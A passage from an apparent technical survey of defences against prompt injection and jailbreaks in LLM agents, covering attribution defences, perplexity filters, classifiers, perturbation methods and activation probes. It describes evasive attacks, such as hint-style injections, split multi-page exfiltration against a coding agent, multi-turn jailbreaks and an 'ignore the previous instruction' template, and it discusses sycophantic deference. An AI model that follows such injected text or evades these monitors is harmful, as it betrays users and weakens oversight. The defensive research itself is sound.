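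On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped every attack from four standard templates with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini but fell from 59.8% to 54.3% on Llama. Under one of the attacks, the average time per task roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 on Llama.

He and colleagues then let an automated attacker that knew the defence make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. On Gemini it beat AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases and MELON in 82%, although MELON had stopped every fixed attack on the same cases. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker had reduced the instruction to a hint that more information was available there. This left no command for AttriGuard to weaken, and the agent treated the visit as a sensible part of its task.

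### Needless blocking

All three defences can flag legitimate dependence on a tool as an attack. Ahad and colleagues measured this error for CausalArmor on their 24 matched cases, using a reconstruction of its score because they had no released code. With Llama scoring and τ = 0, the rule flagged 75% of unauthorised actions but also 62.5% of authorised ones. When they set the threshold low enough to flag no authorised actions, it flagged only 25% of unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

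They designed those cases to be difficult, but the same thing happens in ordinary work. In 29 privileged decisions from harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request outweighed the tool results 75% of the time when the user had supplied the necessary detail, but only 17% of the time when the agent had to look it up.

After a false alarm, CausalArmor cleans the input and tries again, which probably explains why it still completed most ordinary tasks, whereas AttriGuard blocks the call. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, though the difference was within the margin of error. The judging model was stricter with the unauthorised calls it checked, but more unauthorised calls skipped the judge because they exactly matched the rerun.

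Blocking a call doesn't end the task, so these rates do not show how often blocking prevents the user from getting what they asked for. Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard from start to finish on 14 tasks in which outside text conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised outcome fell from 24% of runs to 3%. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked the unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. But in all nine runs where AttriGuard blocked an authorised action, the user did not get the result they had asked for.

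*APEX* (2026) traces the difficulty to the tests themselves, which measure what drove an action, whereas the question is what the user authorised.

### When the user hands over the decision

Suppose the user says "do what the email asks", and the email asks the assistant to forward it. Without the request, the assistant would probably not forward anything, and without the email, the request would not specify an action. If removing either one lowers the probability of forwarding from 0.90 to 0.02, both score 3.81, so at τ = 0 a tiny measurement error determines whether the rule flags the email.

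MELON would raise an alarm, because its neutral prompt also tells the agent to follow instructions in the content. With GPT-4o, it raised nine alarms on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, a rate of 9.28%. All nine came from requests of this kind, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address. Zhu et al. argue that these alarms were correct, because following instructions from an unverified page is dangerous. He et al. removed such cases from their tests.

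*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Some requests specify everything, some leave out details (such as the amount of a bill), and some leave the whole action open. Defences became less effective as users specified less.

How much influence an email should have depends on what the user asked for, not just on the email's content. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested agents on emails under two kinds of user request, one that allowed only reading and one that allowed action. Sending a message was right only when the request allowed action. Classifiers for detecting injected instructions did little better than chance at telling apart two versions of an email that differed by one clause.

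A workable standard is to limit the email's authority to what the user could reasonably have meant. "Do what the email asks" might cover sending an invoice to the accounts department, but not a passport number to a stranger. Many requests will fall between these two, and the agent can ask the user about those. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm flagged calls, instead of blocking them, when false alarms become a problem on long tasks.

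### When a document changes the plan

An agent may also need to depart from the user's literal request. If a user asks for a train ticket for Thursday's meeting, and the organiser's email says the meeting has moved to Friday, the agent should book Friday or at least check with the user. The email is the only reason to choose Friday, so the margin rule may well flag it. AttriGuard's rewriting should preserve the fact that the meeting has moved, so the agent should still book Friday after the email is rewritten.

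But a false email about the meeting would survive too, because rewriting weakens commands and leaves factual claims alone, whether or not they are true. The standard therefore also needs to cover how good the evidence must be. One email may be enough to justify changing a refundable ticket. If an email says that a supplier's bank details have changed, the agent should confirm this through another channel before paying, even if the payment fits the user's request.

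### When several spans act together

Suppose the attacker sends the forwarding line in two separate emails and either copy is enough on its own. CausalArmor removes one email at a time, so each scores 0, below the request's 0.06, and at τ = 0 it flags neither. For a 20-token action, any τ above 0.003 would flag both, but it would also flag irrelevant tool results whenever the request's own score is close to zero. MELON and AttriGuard don't have this weakness, because they keep or rewrite all the outside material together.

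Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several spans, and suggest scoring groups of spans in future work. They argue that attacks in ordinary language usually depend on one decisive instruction, and in their tests CausalArmor caught attacks that unfolded over several turns. This is somewhat reassuring about attacks split into pieces, but copying a complete instruction into a second email is much easier than splitting it.

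An attack can also work when it is split across inputs so that none contains all of it. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Devin, a coding agent, that used two web pages. The first contained instructions to make Devin's files available through a local web server and then visit the second page. The second contained instructions to open that server to the internet and send the attacker its address. To reliably catch this, a defence would have to check each step and also compare the whole sequence of actions with the user's request.

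### Ordinary conversation

In a conversation with no privileged action, CausalArmor never runs and AttriGuard passes the reply straight to the user, but outside text can still do harm. Chang and colleagues give the example of an invoice with an injected instruction to report a total of $50 when the real total is $500. The rule for agents extends fairly well to this case. The assistant should base its summary on what the invoice contains, without following any instruction in it about how to report those contents.

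A user's guess needs a different standard, because the user is entitled to direct the conversation and may also be wrong. One candidate is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

Suppose a model gives Lyon a 20% chance of being the right answer, which is odds of 0.25. Users are three times as likely to guess Lyon when it is right as when it is wrong, so if a user guesses Lyon, the model should raise its odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance. If it goes to 90% instead, its odds are 9, twelve times what the guess justified.

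*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as a model moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. It uses Bayes' rule only as an ideal to compare models with, because nobody knows how reliable the user's guess is in a real conversation. It judges excess only in clear cases, where a model should reject a plainly false claim or accept a reliable correction, and gives no general rule for other cases.

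*BASIL* (2025) offers a way to avoid part of this problem. It treats a stated belief as evidence and measures how far the model's probabilities then depart from Bayes' rule. It also compares two versions of a prompt, one in which an unnamed person predicts an outcome and one in which the user does. If the unnamed person and the user are equally well informed, the two predictions deserve equal weight. Any extra movement towards the user's prediction is then unwarranted, and a researcher can measure it without knowing how strong the evidence is. The comparison would miss any undue deference that the model shows to both.

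Bayes' rule is less useful when a user asks for an opinion of their poem or their moral views, because there may be no agreed fact for the model to assign a probability to. In those cases, developers would have to decide how much the user's hopes should affect the answer.

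## Detecting adversarial inputs from the text and from repeated runs

Many detectors either scan the incoming text for signs of an attack or run the model on several altered copies of the input and measure how much the replies change. They don't check what the user authorised. They also don't need access to the model's activations, so they work with closed models too.

Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, but in the email case it is a stranger who wrote one line of a message.

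### Perplexity filters

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x made of n tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(x_t | the tokens before x_t) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter flags an input whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A small model, separate from the assistant, can compute the perplexity.

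These filters became popular in 2023, after researchers showed that a search program could find a string of about 20 tokens that made a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The strings look like gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement that found nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000.

Averaging perplexity over a whole text can hide a short strange passage. If an email has 190 tokens with a perplexity of 20 and ten more with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole email scores only about 26. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore also scored the text in windows of ten tokens and used the highest score. Both filters caught essentially all of the optimised strings, but the whole-text filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions,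 and the windowed one flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

Later tests used a wider range of attacks, and the filter did much worse. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), found that it caught 38% of optimised strings and none of eight other kinds of jailbreak. Google DeepMind's Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, set the threshold so that 1% of harmless material would trigger the filter. In attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, it caught 75% of injected instructions that included random tokens, but none of those in fluent language. Pratap and colleagues tested 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources and all in fluent prose, at five thresholds and got no alarms in 3,000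 checks.

### Strange text and influential text

A perplexity filter measures how strange a text is, not how much it affects the output. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with GPT-2, an older model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag the typo, which leaves the meaning unchanged, but pass "bad", which reverses it.

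| | Small effect on the output | Large effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | The greeting in the email | The line that makes the assistant forward the email |
| Strange text | The typo "goodd" | A meaningless string that makes a model answer a request it would refuse |

The filter can tell the two rows apart, but influence depends on the column. It catches attacks that happen to be strange but misses the forwarding line because it is an ordinary English sentence. It would also miss a user's guess that the answer is Lyon and a planted trigger that is a common phrase.

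Strange text with a large effect can also be legitimate, as Alice's account number was.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless text gives each new text a score or a verdict. It measures how closely the text resembles the attacks it was trained on, so it can catch attacks written in fluent language. Meta's Prompt Guard is a classifier with 86 million parameters. Llama Guard is a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to identify categories of harm. SelfDefend uses a second language model to check whether the prompt is harmful, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

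Wang, Ji and colleagues compared these tools on attacks against Llama 3 8B. The table shows the share of attacks each tool caught from the prompt alone, and its false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful. The "at least" figures follow from the paper's relative scores.

| Detector | Jailbreaks shared online | Optimised strings | Requests in Bengali | One multi-turn attack | Average over nine attacks | False alarms |
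|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 4% | lowest of all tools tested |
| Llama Guard | 44% | 61% | 5% | 3% | 30% | at least 5% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0.5% | 40% | at least 2% |
| SelfDefend | 73% | 92% | 25% | 30% | 58% | 22% |
| GuardReasoner | 99% | 100% | 65% | 26% | 72% | at least 9% |

Prompt Guard caught every jailbreak shared online but none of the requests in Bengali, so a good average can hide a complete failure on one kind of attack. A miss matters less when the model behind the detector is likely to refuse the request anyway. Llama 3 8B complied with only 4% of the Bengali requests. But a multi-turn attack succeeded 91% of the time without a defence, and every tool in the table missed at least 96% of those attempts.

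A monitor can instead add up suspicion over a conversation. Pratap and colleagues tested one that kept a running total:

G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + ℓ_i)

Here ℓ_i is positive if message i looks more like part of an attack than ordinary conversation, and negative if it looks less like one. The monitor raises an alarm when the total G reaches a threshold. It raised one in only 12% of the conversations where the attack succeeded. When someone splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, each question adds little or nothing to G.

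Shi and colleagues tested classifiers on injected instructions, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and three methods of generating attacks. In one test, a separate model read the retrieved text and Gemini's reply, then judged whether the reply followed instructions in the text. It caught 64% to 89% of attacks, depending on how they were generated, but also flagged 82% of harmless email summaries.

A much better check was to ask Gemini itself whether the text and the reply together showed a successful injection. It caught 65% to 88% of all attacks, and 91% to 99% of those that would have succeeded, with no false alarms on 10,000 summaries of spam emails. This is a fairly demanding test because spam is full of requests to its reader, but it didn't include users who wanted the assistant to act on an email.

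Gupta and Tembey found the opposite pattern. Their detectors, trained to spot whether an injection was present, did best on the attacks that failed. The results probably differ because Gemini could see the reply as well as the suspicious text, and the reply is evidence of what the text did. On Gemini 2.0, though, the strongest attack from each method still succeeded and escaped this check in 18% to 44% of cases.

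Gupta and Tembey also cite a benchmark of attacks on web agents, on which existing detectors did much worse when the attack had no explicit instruction or visible alteration. Results from another benchmark they cite showed that defences could look effective on fixed tests but block helpful instructions from outside sources.

A defence can easily reduce harmful replies if false alarms don't count. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey with the same short title, tested a crude filter that removes words such as "bomb" and "kill" from prompts. Across six models that the researchers could access only through prompts and replies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the filter cut the rate of harmful replies from 26.6% to 9.9%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless open-ended requests by 36 percentage points.

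### Deleting parts of the prompt and rechecking

When text that confuses a classifier hides a harmful request, deleting that text may expose the request. *Erase-and-check* does this for strings at the end of a prompt by deleting the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It runs a safety classifier on the full prompt and every shortened version, and raises an alarm if the classifier flags any of them.

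If an attacker adds a string of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions must be the original request. The method will therefore catch the attack whenever the classifier would have caught the request alone, whatever the string contains. Pratap and colleagues report guaranteed detection rates of 92% and 99% for the two classifiers in the original work.

The guarantee covers only attacks and doesn't limit false alarms. Each extra version checked adds another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, checking 21 versions of a harmless prompt produces at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Errors on such similar texts are correlated, so the actual rate should be lower.

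The method also takes much more computation if the attacker can put the string anywhere. If at most 20 tokens are deleted, a 200-token email has 20 shortened versions when deletions come only from the end, but 3,810 when any continuous passage might be the attack.

Erase-and-check deletes text and tests whether a classifier's verdict changes. It never reruns the assistant, so it does not measure influence the way leave-one-out scoring does. It helps when an attack disguises a harmful request, because deleting the disguise can expose the request. But the forwarding line is itself the harmful part, so deleting it leaves a harmless email and nothing new for the classifier to detect.

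Fluent jailbreaks cause a similar problem because the harmful meaning is spread across the whole prompt. Pratap and colleagues tried deleting up to 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, and attacks succeeded equally often at all three settings. In all 1,800 records, the classifier gave every shortened version of a prompt the same label, safe or unsafe, so deletion added nothing to an ordinary check of the full prompt.

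### Perturbing the prompt and comparing the replies

Other methods rerun the assistant. *SmoothLLM* makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's replies. It checks whether each reply is a refusal and goes with the majority. The method relies on optimised attack strings failing when some of their characters change. In its original tests, such attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time once SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters.

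Let α be the chance that the random changes break the attack in one copy. With N copies, the chance that the vote stops the attack is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Voting helps when each altered copy is likely to break the attack, but otherwise it can do worse than using a single altered copy. With ten copies, the vote stops the attack 99% of the time when α = 0.8, but only 15% of the time when α = 0.3.

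*JailGuard* compares the replies and raises an alarm if their meanings differ too much. Other methods change the wording more thoroughly by paraphrasing, summarising or translating the prompt. All of them test how easily the output changes. This is closer to measuring influence than testing how strange the input looks, because it depends on what the model does. But a small change to the input can reveal only influence that depends on details. A paraphrase of the forwarding line is still an instruction to forward the message, so the replies may agree and all be wrong.

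Small edits to a harmless request can also change the reply a lot. Changing one digit of Alice's account number would send the money elsewhere or make the transfer fail, and deleting "not" from an instruction reverses it. A detector that treats every large change in the reply as suspicious will raise false alarms on such requests.

SmoothLLM caught 98% of optimised strings in the comparison by Wang, Ji and colleagues, but only 11% of the multi-turn attack in the table above. Its average was 51%, with false alarms on at least 11% of the harmless prompts. Hong and colleagues measured both methods on the same six models as the crude word filter:

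| Method | Harmful replies without it | Harmful replies with it | Rise in refusals of harmless open-ended requests | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% | 22.8% | 0.4 points | 104 seconds |
| JailGuard | 26.6% | 16.5% | 26.4 points | 80 seconds |

JailGuard prevented more harm but refused many more legitimate requests. SmoothLLM caused few extra refusals, but it turned a safe reply into a harmful one in 6.7% of cases.

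The fluent jailbreaks collected by Pratap and colleagues succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with a method that votes over seven rewrites. On Microsoft's Phi-4, SmoothLLM appeared to raise the rate from 24% to 38%, and they attribute the increase to SmoothLLM. However, the recorded rate for Phi-4 also fell from 24% to 11% with a perplexity filter that never raised an alarm and so could not have stopped any attacks. The 14-point increase with SmoothLLM may therefore also partly reflect chance variation between runs.

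Paraphrasing can also defend an assistant without any comparison, if the assistant reads only the rewritten text. Shi and colleagues tried this on retrieved material with Gemini 1.5 Flash. For two attack methods, the success rate fell from 98% to 1% and from 84% to 0%, but for a third it fell only from 82% to 40%. Paraphrasing did not reduce the quality of ordinary summaries. In a different test on Gemini 2.0, paraphrased attacks from the three methods still succeeded between 18% and 77% of the time, possibly because the newer model was better at following whatever instructions survived.

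### Lessons from altered images

Researchers faced a similar problem with images in the 2010s, when they found that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. Building classifiers that resisted these changes proved very hard, so many researchers tried to detect altered images instead, which they assumed would be easier. Attackers who adapt to a published detector have often defeated it, both in the work on images and in language-model tests such as those by Shi and colleagues.

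Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two problems are closely related. In his definition, a detector either labels an image or rejects it. It is *robust* for an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that always gives a label and is robust up to ε/2:

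1. Run the detector on the image received, x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

To see why this works, suppose that x̂ is an altered version of x, at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels x̂ directly, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The image it finds, x′, may differ from x, but it is also within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′ and is robust up to ε, its label for x′ must be correct.

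For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search would take far too long for a real neural network, so the result doesn't provide a practical classifier.

The construction does provide a way to check claims about detectors. It needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector is therefore suspect if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied such a classifier. One implied 75% accuracy under attacks where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

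The proof works for any true measure of distance, including the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It could therefore apply to a simple text classifier, but it requires the right answer to stay the same for every input within the chosen distance. That requirement is reasonable for invisible changes to a picture but a poor fit for language, because three edits can turn "good" into "bad".

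Jain and colleagues also point out that attackers altering an image may need to keep the change too small to see, but attackers altering text have little reason to, because people don't usually check what a language model reads. The main limit is how much text the model can take in.

An injected instruction is more like a sticker placed on part of an image, a case that Tramèr explicitly leaves open. The proof requires two small changes to combine into a change at most twice as large. This can fail if the attacker may alter only one continuous passage, because a single passage covering two short alterations at opposite ends of an email would have to span nearly the whole email.

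So the theorem does not show that detecting injected instructions is as hard as resisting them. It also concerns the worst possible input within a given distance, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches most of the attacks people actually send. Erase-and-check uses a small version of the same search, looking through nearby texts for one that its classifier can judge correctly. This search is practical because the method assumes the attack is a short string at the end of the prompt, which leaves only a few texts to check.

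## Detecting anomalies in a model's activations

Whoever runs a model can also record its activations as it processes an input. These may reveal differences that a text filter would miss, because the same sentence produces different activations depending on the surrounding text. Using them takes little extra compute, since the model produces them anyway. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model and read its replies can't access them.

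### Learning what is normal

The simplest detectors never see an attack. They learn what activations look like on ordinary inputs and raise an alarm when new ones look different:

1. Run the model on a set of trusted inputs, such as ordinary emails, and record an activation vector for each, usually from the residual stream at one layer.
2. Fit a reference distribution to these vectors, and score each new vector by its distance from that distribution.
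3. Choose a threshold that few normal inputs exceed. If 1% of ordinary emails exceed it, an assistant that reads 10,000 of them a day will produce about 100 false alarms.

A common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the new vector, μ is the mean of the trusted vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where normal inputs vary little. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because normal inputs often have two high numbers together but almost never have one high and one low.

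The Mahalanobis distance works best when normal activations form a single cloud. If the trusted emails fall into two groups, say English invoices and Japanese newsletters, a vector halfway between the groups is close to the overall mean and gets a low score, even though no trusted email resembles it. The *local outlier factor* deals with this by comparing a vector with its neighbours. It finds the k trusted vectors nearest to x, estimates how crowded the space around x is, and does the same for each neighbour. Then

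LOF(x) = average density around the neighbours of x ÷ density around x

Density here is roughly one divided by the typical distance to the nearest k vectors. A score near 1 means the density around x is similar to the density around its neighbours. If x is about three units from its neighbours, and they are about one unit from theirs, the score is about 3.

A high anomaly score, like high perplexity, does not necessarily mean that an input has a large influence on the model. The first Icelandic email an assistant reads may produce activations far from any in the trusted set and still be harmless.

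### Unusual reasons for ordinary outputs

In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more ambitious goal called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which is to flag an output that the model produced for an unusual reason, even when the output looks normal. For example, a model should compute the answer "Lyon" differently when it is copying the user's guess than when it is recalling the fact. The detector doesn't need a description of the unusual reason in advance, so in principle it could catch a trigger that nobody has discovered.

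Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B fine-tuned to answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models answered correctly when the name was Alice, but when it was Bob they used a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes still gave the right answer.

In an earlier version of these datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by checking for that name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. On Mistral, the change made detection harder, or no easier, on every task except modular addition.

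The table shows the average AUROC across detectors. A dagger marks cases where the model had not properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878† | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
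| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524† |
| Language inference | 0.736 | 0.529† |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415† |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, where the best ranked nearly every case correctly. Results on the other tasks varied widely. On language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the detectors scored close to chance on Llama, but Llama had not learned the quirk there, so they had little to find. Sentiment is a clearer failure, because Llama had learned the quirk and the average detector still scored 0.528. The detectors also seem to have failed on population with Llama, though the dataset's easy and hard questions had opposite correct answers, which may have misled them.

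On modular addition, the detectors scored 0.878 for Mistral even though the model's behaviour had barely changed, so they were probably responding to something else, such as the kind of name in the prompt.

The cases most relevant to Christiano's aim are those where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer. On these, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama, slightly better than where the answers differed (0.790 and 0.712). The detector therefore doesn't depend on the answer being wrong, which is encouraging. But it may not have picked up the faulty reasoning, since a detector that responded to the names would produce the same pattern.

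Changing the distance measure made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Giving a detector unlabelled test examples as well as trusted ones helped more. The best such method averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

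### Detectors trained on attacks

An operator who has examples of attacks can train a detector on them. *PIShield* trains a separate linear probe at each layer to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones, then keeps the layer that does best on held-out examples. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model can combine information from all the earlier tokens. It needs one pass through the model and gives its score before the model writes anything.

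*Attention Tracker* measures whether attention has shifted away from the user's instruction. Only some attention heads respond consistently to attacks, so the first step is to find them, using 30 ordinary sentences and 30 with an added command to ignore the previous instruction and output a certain word. For each head it keeps, the method then computes

focus = A(user's instruction) / [A(user's instruction) + A(outside text)]

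where A is the attention that the head gives to that part of the input from the last position in the prompt. The attack score is one minus the average focus. If the request gets 6% of a head's attention and the email 2%, the focus is 0.75 and the head contributes 0.25. If an injected line changes these shares to 1% and 7%, the head contributes 0.875.

*Role probes* test whether a model represents outside text as a message from someone with authority. Ye and colleagues (2026) trained them by labeling the same documents as system messages, user messages, assistant replies and tool output, so the probes had to learn how the model represents the role. Injections succeeded 2% of the time in the group whose representations least resembled those of user messages, and 70% of the time in the group whose representations most resembled them.

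Dong and colleagues' exposure probe reads the residual stream just before the model starts its reply. They trained it on records of agents at work to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, does not start out as a detector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the lens uses an average:

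J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J_ℓ is an average over many prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ estimates what that vector contributes to the model's final vectors. The model's last step then turns the result into a ranked list of words. If "injection" and "fraud" rank highly while the model processes an email, the model probably represents the email as suspicious.

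Some positions give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group, and learns weights, mostly to discard the bad groups. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

The lens shows only part of a model's processing. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the representations the lens finds, the model still held normal conversations and lost only its more complex abilities. An input could therefore influence a reply through processing the lens doesn't show.

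### Presence and effect

Gupta and Tembey adapted all five methods to the same prompts and tested them on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each prompt contained a user's task followed by outside text, both clearly labelled. There were 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless controls. A GPT-5.6 model judged each reply twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the reply did what the attacker wanted, so merely quoting the injection or warning about it did not count. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

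The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the same harmless controls.

| Detector | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
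| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The usual single score over all attacks doesn't show how differently detectors perform on successful and failed attacks. On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield score almost the same overall, but one is much better on successful attacks and the other on failed ones. On Gemma, PIShield has by far the best overall score, but Attention Tracker and the exposure probe both beat it on successful attacks.

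The split probably reflects what each method measures. PIShield learns to separate clean prompts from injected ones, which makes it better at detecting the blatant attacks that models tend to refuse. A model has to use information from the outside text to carry out an injected instruction, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that use.

Another experiment that Gupta and Tembey cite supports this explanation. The developers of BASIS, a 2026 defence, trained one probe to detect whether an injection was present and another to predict whether it would succeed. The first detected injections perfectly on all six models tested (AUROC 1.000), but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. The second probe averaged 0.953 on that task. Developers who want to detect an effect should therefore train on examples of that effect where they can.

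Dong and colleagues trained the exposure probe on presence, and it reads almost the same position in the prompt as PIShield, but it did better on successful attacks. Neither the label nor the position explains that result, so the training examples may matter a lot.

Gupta and Tembey's method of building their attack set may also have affected the results. They replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, adding text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, such as by telling the model to treat it as "the controlling request". These strengthened attacks make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (41%), so a detector could appear to detect success by responding to the added wording. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, which makes the Qwen result more convincing.

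Attention Tracker also doesn't account for what the user authorised. If a user says "do what the email asks", attention should move to the email.

### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. If the attacks come from one dataset and the harmless texts from another, the probe can succeed by recognising the dataset. Fomin (2026) tested for this by training probes on all but one dataset and testing them on the one left out, and performance fell substantially. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a probe that detected injections against computer-operating agents with an AUROC of 0.998. Differences in length, position or visual appearance could explain that score, so the score was not evidence that the probe recognised malicious content.

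Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, show how to rule out some of these shortcuts. To test whether a model represents a command as an instruction to follow or as data to process, they placed the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", after either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note", with and without quotation marks. With 60 commands and six sets of phrasings, this gave 1,440 prompts per model.

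The strictest test reversed the link between role and quotation marks after training, so a probe that had learned to treat quoted text as data would be wrong. The probes still scored 0.924 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only surface features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508, so those features can't explain the result. The opening phrases still differ between the two roles because the model needs them to determine whether to carry out the command.

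### From reading a signal to changing an action

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use that information when it acts. Yu and colleagues edited the activations to test whether it does.

They first took pairs of genuine requests, one that called for a weather tool and one that called for a calculator. They ran both through Qwen and copied one component of the weather request's activations into the calculator run, at the last position of the prompt. This was the component along the *role direction*, which runs from the average activation for data to the average for instructions. At layers 18 to 22, copying it switched the model's choice to the weather tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, while copying everything else switched it in only 4% to 7%. At layers 8 to 16, copying the role component never switched the choice, even though the role was already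 readable before layer 18.

The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer where the signal affects the model's action. The role direction may also represent more than role, because changing the component along it changed which tool the model chose, even though both requests were genuine instructions and differed only in the tool they needed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows the model's choice is sensitive to the edit, but doesn't show how an unedited model makes that choice.

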